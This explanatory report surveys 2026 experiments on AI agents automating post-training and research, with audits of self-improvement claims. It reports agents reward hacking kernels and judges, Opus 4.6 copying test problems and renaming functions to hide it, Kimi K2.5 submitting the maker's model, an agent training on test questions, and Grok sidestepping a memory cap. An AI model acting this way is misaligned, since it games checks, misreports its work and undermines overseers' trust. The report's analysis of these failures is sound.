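The final agent beats the original on all four tests, so the search did produce a better research agent. Its advantage over the human-built agent is less certain. The advantage is clear on ALE-Bench, small on MLE-Bench and negligible on FML-Bench, and the weather result comes from three runs on one task. But ALE-Bench is a poor place to compare the search with two years of human work, because the human-built agent did no better there than the stripped-down agent the search started from.

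Another test looked for false speed-ups, which matter a great deal for training efficiency. The agents wrote kernels and saw only how fast each one ran on its own. The researchers then put the kernels into programs that train small models. If a kernel had appeared more than 2 per cent faster but crashed in real training or kept less than half of its speed-up, they counted it as *reward hacking*, which means raising a measured score without achieving what the score was meant to measure. This happened in 21 of 38 cases for the original agent and 12 for the final one. The human-built agent had 15. The improvement is encouraging because nobody had selected for it, but almost a third of the final agent's kernels still failed this test.

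Weco's human-built agent was the outer agent throughout the main run, so none of the improved agents did any rewriting. Srikanth and colleagues call the process recursive because each rewrite starts from the last accepted version, and they claim recursion only "at the harness layer".

The researchers tested the stronger claim separately, in what they call an *ignition test*. They restarted the search from the best agent of the first 50 steps, using that agent as the improver, and compared it with the human-built improver that had produced it. After three runs of 50 steps with each, the average grades were 0.780 with the new improver and 0.782 with the old one. The new improver got close to its final grade after about 20 steps and the old one after about 40, but with only three runs each, the researchers regard the result as inconclusive. Both averages are also very close to the main run's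 0.778, so these tasks may leave little room for further gains with this model. If so, even a much better improver could not have reached a much higher grade.

### A-Evolve-Training

AIDE² did not change any model's weights. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an Amazon system in which agents ran the post-training of a Nemotron model with 30 billion weights for a public logic puzzle competition. In each of four rounds, one agent reran the standard recipe to measure random variation, while seven others tried different changes to the data and training settings. Every round started from the same code, which people had already checked. Only a written search policy carried over between rounds, and another agent updated it after each one.

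The system's score on the competition's public leaderboard rose from 0.80 to 0.82, 0.84, 0.85 and finally 0.86. The best human entry scored 0.87, and the system ranked 8th out of about 4,000.

The agents used an internal test to decide what to try. In the third round, they raised the score on this test from 0.84 to a record 0.93, largely by training the model on the equation puzzles it was worst at, but the leaderboard score hardly moved. When they trained the model less on equations, the internal score for those puzzles fell, but the leaderboard score did not. The policy for the fourth round was therefore to look for changes that might lower the internal score but would help on the leaderboard. The internal score fell to 0.89, and the leaderboard score rose to its highest value.

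The system changed what it counted as evidence, which Shi and colleagues see as a discovery. That seems generous, because people had already instructed the system, in its fixed rules, to treat the leaderboard as the final authority and to watch for a gap between the two scores. The agents applied this rule well, which is useful, but they didn't invent it. The system also used the leaderboard in its search, consulting it after every round, so the 0.86 isn't a score on an untouched test.

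It's unclear whether the system became a better improver. Each round began from the same code, so the experiment somewhat resembles a swap test, with the last policy reaching 0.86 from the point where the first had reached 0.82. But the policy also contains the best settings found so far, so later rounds started with part of the answer. A fairer comparison would apply both policies to a new model and new puzzles. The Nemotron model also never became the researcher. Shi and colleagues don't consider the result evidence that recursive self-improvement is close to solved, and they point out that it comes from a single campaign with one model and one benchmark.

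*Sage-Evolve-Preview* (2026) describes a system with a similar response built in. When progress stalls, it changes what it measures, in case the old test had stopped being informative. Scores from before and after the change are then no longer comparable, so the system could appear to improve only because it switched to an easier test. A fixed outside test prevents this. Chen, Zhu and Zheng found 14 studies in which a system alters its own evaluator or tests, and eight of them report no fixed outside test.

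### A five-level scale

In September 2026, researchers in China published a preprint on what it would take to build "the last AI built by humans". According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, the preprint ranks systems from Level 1, where people lead the development, to Level 5. At higher levels, systems increasingly identify their own weaknesses and decide how to address them, and eventually they improve the way they improve themselves. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a paper on agents for robots, seems to describe the same scale, which it credits to Duan and colleagues. It places its own system at the first three levels and does not claim the fifth.

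The scale helps describe how much of the work a system has taken over, but it can't replace a swap test. Hyperagents, the successor to the Darwin Gödel Machine, can edit the procedure that modifies its agents, which sounds like Level 5. Only a comparison can show whether the edited procedure is better than the original.

Peter Bentley, a professor of digital biology at University College London, told Live Science that the idea of AI generating better and better AIs by itself is "nonsense". He argues that a system would also have to improve its own training and hardware and test itself exhaustively in the real world. This is a good objection to full independence from people, but a weaker one to the narrower claim that one round of improvement can help the next, because that needs no new hardware.

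### How false gains arise

Some false gains are pure luck. Suppose that an agent proposes 99 changes that make no difference at all, and that each test score contains some random error. Counting the original, there are 100 equally good versions. The second version tested has a one in two chance of scoring higher than the first, the third has a one in three chance of setting a new record, and so on. A loop that keeps every new record will therefore accept, on average:

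1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2 changes

If the random errors have a standard deviation of two points, the last version accepted will appear about five points better than the original. Its true gain is zero, so the average advantage disappears on a fresh test. Chen, Zhu and Zheng use this calculation as a benchmark for how much apparent improvement luck alone can produce. Real loops are more complicated because errors on the same tasks tend to be correlated.

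The seven accepted rewrites of AIDE² came from one of three complete runs. The other two runs accepted two and four, so the average was 4.3, almost exactly what luck would produce. The number of accepted rewrites is therefore no evidence that the search works. The evidence comes from the four outside benchmarks, where an agent that had only been lucky would have scored about the same as the original.

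The effect also appeared in practice in a study of a system called Athanor. Researchers retested 23 of the best candidates, and for 19 of them the first score was higher than the average of the later ones.

Reusing a benchmark creates a second kind of false gain, because a search repeatedly tested on the same problems gradually adapts to them. The Mendel Gödel Machine, another relative of the Darwin version, raised its accuracy from 50.8 to 93.2 per cent on the 60 problems it evolved on. The same agent gained 10 and 13.3 points on two sets of new problems, so the improvement was real but less than a third as large as the original figures suggested. Company claims may have the same problem. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026) reports that a model spent 100 rounds rewriting a programming harness and gained 30 per cent on in-house evaluations, but outsiders can't tell how much of that gain would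 remain on problems the company hadn't used.

Reward hacking is a different problem, because a score can be perfectly repeatable and still be wrong. In a robotics study that Chen, Zhu and Zheng cite, the evaluator counted a reach as successful once the arm came within a certain distance of the target. The agent learned to stop exactly at that distance, so it repeatedly passed the test but never completed the actual task in 123 rounds. A model that acts as judge can have loopholes too. In another study, the share of answers that a model's own judge accepted rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while the share that matched the hidden correct answers stayed at 20 per cent.

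No single precaution catches all of this. Repeating the final evaluation exposes a lucky score, but only repeating the whole search shows whether the method reliably finds improvements. Neither detects a loophole, because a loophole works every time. Hidden tests detect adaptation to familiar problems. In AIDE², about a quarter of the rejected rewrites that received a grade had beaten the current best on the public score and were rejected because of their private grade. But a hidden test with the same flawed judge has the same loophole, so both the problems and the scoring have to be independent. The kernel test got an independent score by measuring speed in real training. Researchers can also run the loop with shuffled feedback. The loop can't learn anything from that feedback, so any gain that remains is false.

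### How often researchers run these tests

To see how common such precautions are, Chen, Zhu and Zheng searched for papers up to 17 October 2026 that mention recursive self-improvement. They found 114 that ran and evaluated an improvement loop, and 90 of these applied the term to their own system. Of those 90 papers, 60 per cent tested the final system on tasks that were not used in any selection, and only 22 per cent ran the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently.

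The gap between claims and evidence is widest for the most important claim here, that a system became a better improver. Twenty-six of the studies make this claim and 23 report some related comparison, but only four ran a swap test, which gives the earlier and later improvers identical starting systems and equal budgets. The later improver did better in three of the four. Results were mixed for the fourth, an older system called STOP, whose later improver helped with GPT-4 but not with two weaker models. MASS, one of the three successes, also has a problem with its scoring, because its scores rose when a model judged the answers but stayed flat on two benchmarks that check answers by running code.

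So the audit shows that 22 claims haven't been tested in a way that would settle them, not that they are false. Researchers could reasonably reply that the test is very expensive. Srikanth and colleagues, who don't claim a better improver and aren't among the 26, did six extra runs of 50 steps each and still got an inconclusive answer. Researchers could also argue that the practical question is whether a changing improver is worth having, and that comparing it with a fixed one answers this. Seven studies made that comparison, and the changing improver did better in all of them. These are good reasons to publish such results, but they don't support the stronger claim.

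The audit itself is also open to question, because a language model did much of the initial classification. It disagreed with a human coder in 177 cases, and a third reader sided with the human in 174 of them. But correcting the errors makes the field look worse. In the random sample that people checked, only 45 per cent of the studies that call their own system recursive used untouched tasks, and 14 per cent ran and tested the loop more than once. A separate coder also reviewed every improver comparison, so the figure of four out of 26 is more reliable than the rest.

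### SelfImprove-Bench

Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SelfImprove-Bench*, ran new experiments instead of reviewing old ones. They had three systems improve themselves by playing six text-based games, with the underlying model fixed. ACE collects advice in a playbook, AHE revises its prompts, tools and harness, and Hyperagents uses an improver to rewrite the agent's code. The researchers then tested each agent on games increasingly unlike those it had practised on. They express the result as the share of the possible improvement that the agent achieved:

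share of the gap closed = (score after − score before) / (reference score − score before)

With three systems and six games, there are 18 combinations. Scores rose in 16 of them on new instances of the same game at the same difficulty, so most of the gains came from more than memorising answers. Scores rose in 14 combinations on harder instances, but in only nine on a different game that requires a similar ability. In eight combinations, agents scored lower when they returned to a game they had already played, so they had also lost some of what they had learned.

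Transfer could depend on direction. All three systems did better at the game Sweepmine after practising on Hero, but practising on Sweepmine made all three slightly worse at Hero. Some individual results are fragile because two of the games had only five test tasks each and the formula exaggerates changes near the top of the scale. A fall from 0.903 to 0.728 became −179 per cent because there was so little left to gain.

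The people who build these systems could reply that games are a poor stand-in for research, and that AIDE² did carry over to weather forecasting, which was nothing like its practice tasks. Xu and colleagues present the games as a complement to more realistic tests, and they left out methods that train the model's weights. Broad transfer also may not be necessary for training efficiency. An agent that only got better at making training efficient would be valuable even if it were hopeless at games. But it would still have to keep its advantage as the training code changed, and the lower scores on harder instances and familiar games suggest that it might not.

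The main comparisons in SelfImprove-Bench measure how well an agent plays before and after practice. None of them tests whether the practised version of Hyperagents trains the same beginner better than the original does.

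## How much of the process do people still design?

In most of the experiments described so far, people decided which part of training an agent could change, such as a single script or kernel. In several tests from 2026, researchers instead gave an agent a base model and had it carry out all of post-training, choosing the data, method and settings itself.

### PostTrainBench

*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) used four small base models (1.7 to 4 billion weights) and seven tests of skills such as mathematics, programming and health advice. In each run, an agent had ten hours on one H100 chip to make one model as good as possible at one test. The agent could search the web but received no starting code or data. The rules forbade training on the test questions, changing the scoring or submitting a different model.

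The best agent, based on Claude Opus 4.6, raised the base models' weighted average score from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent. The assistants that the models' makers had built from them averaged 51.1 per cent.

The starting figure of 7.5 per cent exaggerates how much the agent improved the models. Base models can often answer a question but not in the format the test requires, and putting a few worked examples in the prompt, without any training, raises their average to 18.1 per cent. The best agent's lead over that figure comes almost entirely from one test, function calling, in which a model writes a correctly formed instruction for another program. The agent's models averaged 75.9 per cent on that test, compared with 1.7 per cent for untrained models given examples. On the other six tests, the agent's models scored at most three points better than the untrained models and as much as seven points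 worse.

The agents were free to use any training method, but all of them relied on supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model on examples of good answers. People had designed this method and described it many times on the web. Only agents based on Claude also tried reinforcement learning, always as a second stage. The agents otherwise spent their time revising their data and settings, sometimes through ten versions of a script.

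An agent could beat a professional team on a narrow target. One based on GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on a test of function calling, where Google's assistant version scores 67 per cent. The agent had ten chip-hours and official post-training takes thousands, but this comparison overstates the gain in training efficiency because Google trained its model to do many things and the agent trained it for one test. The same agent also trained on that test's own questions in runs on three of the four base models. Runs that the researchers' automatic judge flagged for cheating received the base model's score, so the 89 per cent presumably comes from a run that passed.

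Agents cheated often enough to affect how much they can be left to judge for themselves. In one set of runs, the language model acting as judge raised 23 flags, 12 of them in the 84 runs by Opus 4.6, the best agent. In one case, Opus 4.6 had copied test problems into its training data and renamed the functions, apparently to hide the copying. After several failed attempts at training, Kimi K2.5 handed in the maker's finished assistant and said so in a comment. People still had to decide what counted as cheating and build a way to detect it.

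The best score more than doubled in about six months, from the 9.9 per cent reached by Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025.

### Do agents need procedures written by people?

An agent may know how to train a model and still work badly, for instance by starting a nine-hour training run with six hours left. In *AutoTrainess*, Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026) tested whether instructions from experienced people would help. They wrote procedures and scripts for planning, preparing data, training, evaluating and keeping a log. For example, the agent must check how the test formats its questions before choosing a format for the training data, and it must do a small trial run before a long one.

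On PostTrainBench, these procedures raised the score of an agent based on GPT-5.4 from 23.2 to 26.9 per cent. An agent based on DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a weaker model, gained twice as much, from 12.1 to 19.6 per cent. The GPT-5.4 agent's gain is not very certain, because when Rank and colleagues tested GPT-5.4 themselves, its average score had a standard deviation of 2.4 points between runs.

The parts of the system also depended on one another. On one of the four base models, the agent scored 32.6 per cent with all four procedures and 26.7 per cent with none. When only the training procedure was removed, it scored 20.2 per cent, lower than with no procedures at all.

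### RSI Arena

In PostTrainBench each model had to be good at only one thing. *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) set the more realistic task of building a general assistant. Ten agents, each based on a different frontier model, started from the same Nvidia base model with about 30 billion weights. Each agent had 1,000 chip-hours and $300 for its own model calls, and the first stage lasted six days. The agents did not know which tests the organisers would use.

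Nvidia had already turned this base model into an assistant, so Huang and colleagues measured how much of the gap between the base model and Nvidia's assistant each agent's model closed. They took the median across the 12 tests on which Nvidia's assistant led by more than ten points. The agent based on GPT-6 Astra closed 76 per cent of the gap, and the other nine closed between 32 and 57 per cent.

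All ten models worked as assistants, a real advance on what the PostTrainBench agents managed. But Nvidia's assistant, the standard they were compared against, was tested with its step-by-step reasoning switched off. It scored only 21.7 per cent on a set of competition mathematics problems, while one agent's model, trained on long chains of reasoning, scored 66.7. Nvidia's assistant would have scored higher with reasoning on.

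People also compared the models' answers without knowing which model had written them. They rated Nvidia's assistant slightly above the Astra agent's model, at 1,182 to 1,161. But the longer answer won 72 per cent of the votes that had a clear winner, and after a statistical adjustment for length and formatting, the two models were level.

The agents' recipes were again very similar. All ten agents began with supervised fine-tuning on public instruction data, most often a collection called Tülu 3, which a human team had assembled for this purpose. Six then used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers with one marked as better. So although nobody told the agents which data to use, a good deal of human design reached their models through the data they downloaded.

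The ten agents' progress was unrelated to how many chip-hours they used. The agent based on Gemini 3.8 Flash stopped after 12 hours, having used 19 of its 1,000 chip-hours, and closed 41 per cent of the gap. The agent based on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash used 999 and closed the same share. The agents lost much of their time to memory errors, storage limits and queues, and they often picked their final model using their own narrow tests. Agents may be able to save time and compute simply by working more carefully.

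### Learning from users

In the second stage, each agent received the votes on its own model, together with the questions and answers, and had three more days to improve it. The median change in test score was only 2 points of the gap, although the Astra agent's score rose from 76 to 87 per cent.

Human ratings improved more, with eight of the ten models getting closer to Nvidia's. The DeepSeek agent's model gained the most, going from 207 rating points behind to 35 behind, and its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. One agent concluded from the votes that length was "the only lever". Not every gain came from length, since another model gained 98 points while its answers stayed the same size, but the agents clearly learned what voters rewarded as well as what was wrong with their models. The MiniMax M3.1 Flash agent's model gained 68 rating points but lost 18 points of progress on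 the tests, mainly because it stopped ending answers in the required format.

The experiment can't show how much the votes themselves helped, because no agent had the extra three days without them.

### What the organisers fixed

Huang and colleagues write that no human selected the training data or wrote the training code, and nothing in their account contradicts this. They did, however, decide almost everything around it:

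- the goal, which was to train the strongest model possible
- the base model, the time, the chip-hours and the money
- the harness, the shared cluster of 64 chips and its limits on storage and job length
- the rules, such as the ban on training on test questions or using another agent's work
- the 20 tests, the voting and the formula that turned votes into ratings
- the second stage, including which feedback the agents would see

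The organisers also had to step in once. Agents were reserving far more memory than they needed. They faced no penalty for this, but it left chips idle and blocked other agents' jobs. The organisers capped memory at 64 gigabytes per chip. A minute later, the agent based on Grok 4.7 changed its jobs from one chip with 80 gigabytes to two chips with a total of 120, which was within the cap.

Even when agents design the method, they work towards the goal people wrote, so what people leave out of it matters too. The organisers' instructions did not mention safety, and in the first stage three of the ten agents produced models that gave more useful help with harmful requests than the base model did.

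And the process was not recursive. The agents trained a separate, smaller model, while the models that did the training stayed as they were.

### Athanor

In another experiment, agents caught up with the model's maker. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, had a team of four agents based on Claude Opus 5.5 train a base model with 4 billion weights from the Qwen family, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Athanor is the system whose best first scores mostly fell on retesting. Each agent had eight chips. After 104 hours, at a cost of about $12,000, the team's model averaged 67.3 on six tests, compared with 66.5 for Alibaba's official assistant. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, it scored 48.2 and the official assistant 47.9. These differences are too small to count as a win, but matching the official assistant is still impressive.

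The difference between the two experiments' results can't be attributed to better agents alone, because the Athanor agents worked on a much smaller model, as a team, and with about three times as many chip-hours as each RSI Arena agent. They could also see their scores on the six main tests as they worked, down to individual answers. The hidden tests used different questions but covered the same skills, so the agents always knew which skills would be tested.

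Zhou and colleagues gave the agents in Athanor no research advice, which they say they learned from earlier versions. Those versions made agents fill in a form for each recipe and get approval for each experiment. Zhou and colleagues report that this held back stronger agents more than it helped them, but they give no figures. Their experience seems to contradict Yu and colleagues, whose procedures did help. One explanation is that Athanor's agents were based on a later and much stronger model, since the weaker of Yu and colleagues' two models gained more from guidance.

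In Athanor, people's design work had shifted to the environment in which the agents worked. Zhou and colleagues supplied starter code for each common training method, a pool of public data with the test questions removed, and services that ran jobs and recovered from failures. After each campaign, they read the agents' logs, looked for what had slowed the agents down, and improved the tools. An operator set the goal and length of each campaign.

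The winning recipe used known methods in sequence: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, averaging the weights of several models, and training a model on its own output. The agents chose the order and made some small changes. Within the first hour, all four chose the same public collection of worked solutions, and they rarely checked whether its answers were correct. Zhou and colleagues did not let them consult a stronger model, but stronger models had written much of the public data.

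### Can agents design the training algorithm itself?

All of these agents assembled existing methods. A new method would be worth more, because every later training run could use it. In *AI4AI-Bench*, Chi, Li and colleagues (2026) tried to measure the ability to invent new methods separately from the skills of collecting data and adjusting settings.

They took ten research programs, each built around a different kind of training algorithm, and gave agents four hours on one chip to improve the algorithm. Afterwards they ran the changed program from the beginning for up to 12 hours and scored the result with a test the agents could not use. To combine ten different measures, they gave a score of 0.1 for matching the original algorithm and 1 for a perfect result. Anything in between scores:

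score = 0.1 + 0.9 × share of the distance from the original result to a perfect one

One task is to remove weights from a finished model with as little damage as possible. The original algorithm leaves a perplexity of 53.4, which is a loss of 3.98. A change that cuts the perplexity to 16.2 lowers the loss to 2.79, which is 30 per cent of the way to zero, and receives a score of 0.37.

The 290 attempts averaged 0.166. The best system, based on Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250, or about a sixth of the distance. In 124 attempts the result was worse than the original.

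These scores look lower than they should because no algorithm could reach a loss of zero, which would mean predicting every word of a text with certainty. Chi and colleagues also don't report how far human researchers would get in the same four hours. The changes the agents made are more informative. Of the 263 submissions that changed anything, 141 left the learning procedure as it was and altered things such as the length of training, the settings, or the size of the model. The other 122 changed how the model learned, and they scored 0.226 on average, compared with 0.126 for the rest.

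Chi and colleagues conclude that the gains come from changing how the model learns, and that most agents never try this. The second claim is well supported, but the first is less certain because the most capable agents may both attempt deeper changes and write better code. When the agents had more time to reason, the share that attempted such changes rose from 8 to 64 per cent and the average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196, but the extra time could have raised each independently.

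The result is also relevant to the forum dispute over whether autoresearch merely reinvents the tuning of settings. Chi and colleagues cite a comparison in which an autoresearch agent's edits behaved like a search over settings, and two conventional tuning programs did better than the agent. An agent did find the missing scaling factor in nanochat, so agents can do more than tune settings, though apparently they often do only that.

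### What Anthropic reports about its own work

Public experiments use small models and short deadlines. Leading AI companies have far more compute and data, and some publish self-reported figures on how much of their research they have automated.

Anthropic states that as of May 2026, Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from the low single digits before February 2025. The figure covers all merged code, not just training code, and it measures who wrote the code rather than who designed it. The code counts as Claude's whether an engineer specified a function in full detail or only mentioned that something was broken.

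Some of Anthropic's examples are closer to design. After a routine upgrade began to crash tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude some text about the problem and access to the machines. Claude tested one setting after another and found the cause, an obscure debugging option, in about two hours. In May 2026, Claude succeeded on 76 per cent of the most open-ended tasks of this kind, up 50 percentage points from six months earlier, though another Claude model judged what counted as success. Anthropic says that in engineering, people supply the goal but no longer need to supply the method. It acknowledges that Claude is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

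In September 2026 the company published a more direct figure. According to Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, Claude "leads" 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The figure uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that runs from level 0 (no AI involvement) to level 5 (no human involvement). "Leads" is level 4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. "Collaborates" is level 3, where the AI does large pieces of the work under close human direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes level 5 as a system that identifies a problem, decides what to do about it, develops and tests a solution, and puts it into use. Claude did not reach level 5 in any of the work Anthropic measured.

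More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above. Subtracting the 26 per cent at level 4 leaves about two-thirds at level 3, so people at Anthropic were still closely directing most of the work in August.

The number warrants some caution because of how it was produced. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) reports that Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and messages of July 2026. Claude studied how each kind of task was done, and a separate Claude model assigned the level. A model may overrate its own part, and written records can miss conversations in which researchers settled the approach before using Claude. The share of work also doesn't measure its importance. Deciding which model to train next is a tiny part of a company's work by volume, but it is probably one of the last parts people will give up.

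Supervision can also involve less human review than the word suggests. Raj reports that about 30,000 agents were working on Anthropic's main internal platform at any time in August. An automatic monitor checks every action before it happens, and a second system flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review, of which people see about 50. These checks are for dangerous behaviour rather than research quality, but they illustrate how little of the agents' work people could read.

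### Research with a fixed score

Anthropic has also reported an experiment in which agents carried out a research project from start to finish. The project, mentioned earlier for its poor transfer to larger models, tested whether a weak model can supervise a stronger one. The strong model learns from the weak model's answers, some of which are wrong. Two human researchers closed 23 per cent of the gap between the weak model's own score and the score the strong model achieves when it trains on correct answers. A group of Claude agents closed 97 per cent. The researchers spent about a week on the problem, which is 80 hours in total if each worked 40. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, ten times as long, and used about $18,000 of compute.

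The agents proposed the hypotheses, designed every experiment and shared their findings with one another. People chose the problem and wrote the scoring rubric. This gave the agents a score to raise by repeated trial, which is what they do best. Much of the difficulty in research comes earlier, in finding a question worth asking and a way to judge the answers. The poor transfer to production models suggests that here, too, the score was not quite the right measure.

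### Choosing the next step

Anthropic tested research judgement more directly using real sessions in which its researchers had worked with Claude on an open-ended problem, such as a training run that kept crashing. It picked 129 moments at which the researcher had taken a wrong turn. For each one, it showed a model only what had happened up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude model, which could see how the session had ended, then decided whether the model's suggestion or the researcher's choice was better.

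Claude Opus 4.5, the best model in November 2025, won 51 per cent of these comparisons, and Claude Mythos Preview won 64 per cent in April 2026. But the researcher had made a poor choice in all of these cases, so a model could win without being especially good. In a second set of 127 moments, when the researcher had made a strong choice, the models won only about 20 per cent of the time.

Taken together, the two results suggest when it would pay to let the model decide. If a share *q* of a researcher's choices are poor ones, the model wins:

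0.64q + 0.20(1 − q)

This exceeds one half only when *q* is above 68 per cent. The calculation is crude, because real choices are not all clearly good or clearly bad. Still, replacing all of the researchers' choices with the model's would make the research worse unless researchers go wrong about two times out of three. A model could be useful as a second opinion long before it could usefully replace them, provided the researcher can tell when to follow its advice.

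The improvement from 51 to 64 per cent in five months is the better argument that judgement could be automated too. Anthropic adds that automating judgement may not be necessary, because most progress in AI comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. If that is right, people could still choose the direction while contributing only a small part of the work.

### OpenAI's research intern

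In a September 2026 post, *Research acceleration*, OpenAI announced that by its own measurements it had built an "automated research intern". The company uses this term for a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The system works under human direction, and OpenAI says people still set its research priorities.

Calling the agents "interns" seems fair. *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that people had to intervene in more than half of the agents' successful tasks lasting four to eight hours. A success rate alone would therefore overstate what the agents do by themselves, because a success can include a good deal of human help.

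### What outsiders found

*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reached a less favourable conclusion. Kirgis and colleagues gave agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The papers were unpublished, so the agents could not have read the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly.

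Two projects are a very small sample, and authors may judge a rival answer to their own question harshly. But the result is still a useful contrast with the supervision experiment, where the agents had a score to raise and beat people by a wide margin. In these projects the work had to convince experts, and it failed to even though the engineering was done.

Sarma, Steratore and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Recursive Self-Improvement and Automated AI Research and Development*, published by the American research organisation RAND in October. They conclude that no disclosed system sets its own research agenda or designs its own successors. That conclusion covers only disclosed systems, and they point out that AI companies don't systematically report how much of their research is automated, how much compute goes to experiments that AI systems direct, or how much of a model's improvement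 comes from AI systems' ideas. The last figure would come closest to showing how much people still design. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, similarly describes the evidence as almost fully dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases" by companies.

### Who decides what

The table applies the four questions from the beginning to each case. People still choose the goal and pay for the compute in every case, but agents have taken over much of the method. Both judge the work. Agents constantly evaluate their own intermediate results, while people choose the final test and sometimes decide whether to believe its result.

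| Case | Goal | Method | Final judgement | Compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank and colleagues, PostTrainBench | Researchers, one test per run | Agents, nearly always with supervised fine-tuning | Existing tests, with a model checking for cheating | Researchers |
| Yu and colleagues, AutoTrainess | Researchers | Agents, following procedures written by people | The same tests | Researchers |
| Huang and colleagues, RSI Arena | Organisers | Agents, mostly with public data and known methods | Tests and human votes | Organisers |
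| Zhou and colleagues, Athanor | Operator | Agents, with tools and starter code from people | Tests, some of them hidden | Researchers |
| Chi and colleagues, AI4AI-Bench | Researchers | Agents, who often left the algorithm alone | A test hidden from the agents | Researchers |
| Anthropic, supervision experiment | People at Anthropic | Agents | A scoring rubric written by people | Anthropic |
| Anthropic, the 26 per cent that Claude "leads" | People, through a high-level prompt | Mostly Claude | People supervise | Anthropic |
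| OpenAI, research intern | People at OpenAI | Agents, often with human intervention | People at OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Kirgis and colleagues | The original papers' questions | Agents | The papers' authors | Researchers |

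## What limits the gains in training efficiency?

Agents now choose much of the method, and a company can run thousands of them at once, but several limits could still keep training efficiency from improving much faster than it did when people did all the research. Some would apply to any researcher, however able. For example, Cunningham and colleagues point out that if a kernel already uses 50 per cent of its chip's capacity, nobody can make it more than twice as fast on that chip. Other limits come from present agents or the companies that run them, and better models or different ways of working could remove these.

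### Do ideas get harder to find?

Researchers tend to make the easy improvements first. A standard model by the economist Charles Jones, which METR applies to training, captures this:

growth rate of efficiency = research effort / A^β

Here *A* is the efficiency reached so far, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, each 1 per cent gain in efficiency takes the same amount of work. If β is 1, the work needed for a 1 per cent gain doubles each time efficiency doubles.

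Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and others, which found that β is well above 0 in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady progress has required more and more research. Studies of software and AI algorithms also point to diminishing returns. Pretraining efficiency seems to have grown about threefold a year, but only while leading AI companies were roughly tripling their staff and experimental compute each year.

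The NanoGPT speedrun is a partial exception. METR interviewed two prolific contributors and had a language model estimate the hours of work behind each record. A 1 per cent improvement took about 16 hours, or $2,500 at $150 an hour, and this barely changed as the training time fell from 3 minutes to 1.5. That implies a β close to 0. METR was surprised by this and doubts that the pattern would hold over a wider range. The estimates of hours are also rough. The contributors said that the remaining ideas were getting harder to find, but that their tools and intuitions had improved enough to compensate.

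Agents ran into diminishing returns much sooner. METR gave agents based on six models up to $10,000 each, including the cost of chips, to improve on a speedrun record from March 2026. At the estimated cost of human work, $10,000 would buy an improvement of about 4 per cent. Claude Opus 4.8 managed about 1.5 per cent and GPT-5.5 about 1 per cent, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 found no improvements that held up when retested. METR summarises such results as an *expenditure horizon*, the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more than the person only below that budget. The horizon was $3,300 for Opus 4.8 and $2,300 for GPT-5.5. These figures depend heavily on the estimated cost of human work. If a 1 per cent improvement by people cost $1,000, both horizons would fall below $200.

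Even if an agent beats a person on a small budget, running it many times adds little, according to METR. METR compares research to picking apples, where an agent that can reach only the lower branches strips them quickly and a second agent of the same height finds little left. GPT-5.5 produced about 650 versions of the code, most of which combined the same few settings. The speedrun's maintainer would have accepted about 70 per cent of the two newest models' ideas but called the changes "mostly fiddling with knobs".

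The comparison with humans is somewhat unfair to the agents, because experiments made up 70 to 90 per cent of their costs in most runs, while the human figure leaves out the cost of chips. But METR expects that cheaper experiments would hardly raise the maximum improvement. A better model might raise it, since the current maximum reflects the limits of present systems. In Prime Intellect's August test, for instance, newer models did far better than older ones.

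### How fast has efficiency been improving?

Judging how much agents add requires knowing the normal rate of progress, but published estimates differ greatly. The usual reference, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, found that the pretraining compute needed for a given performance fell by about two-thirds each year between 2012 and 2023. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* lists this estimate with two similar ones, including a guess by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that efficiency improves about fourfold a year.

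Other estimates are far from this range. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates about 1.6 times a year with data and model size fixed. In *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Epoch AI considers a rate of ten times a year or more possible but stresses how uncertain all such figures are. The highest estimate is in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025).

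| Estimate | Yearly gain | What it covers | Time to cut compute to a tenth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gundlach | 1.6 times | Fixed data and model size | 4.9 years |
| Ho and colleagues | 3 times | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 2.1 years |
| Epoch AI, high case | 10 times | Better algorithms and data | 1 year |
| MIRI | 16 to 60 times | Catching up, including post-training, 2023–2025 | 7 to 10 months |

MIRI's figure is so high partly because it tracks, for each level of capability, the models that reached that level with less training compute than any before them. Matching a level is easier than reaching it first, because later developers know it is possible and can often use published methods. The figure also includes post-training, which improved quickly in those years. Some newer models reason at length before they answer, so running them takes more compute, which offsets part of the savings in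 training. Developers may also have tuned newer models to the tests.

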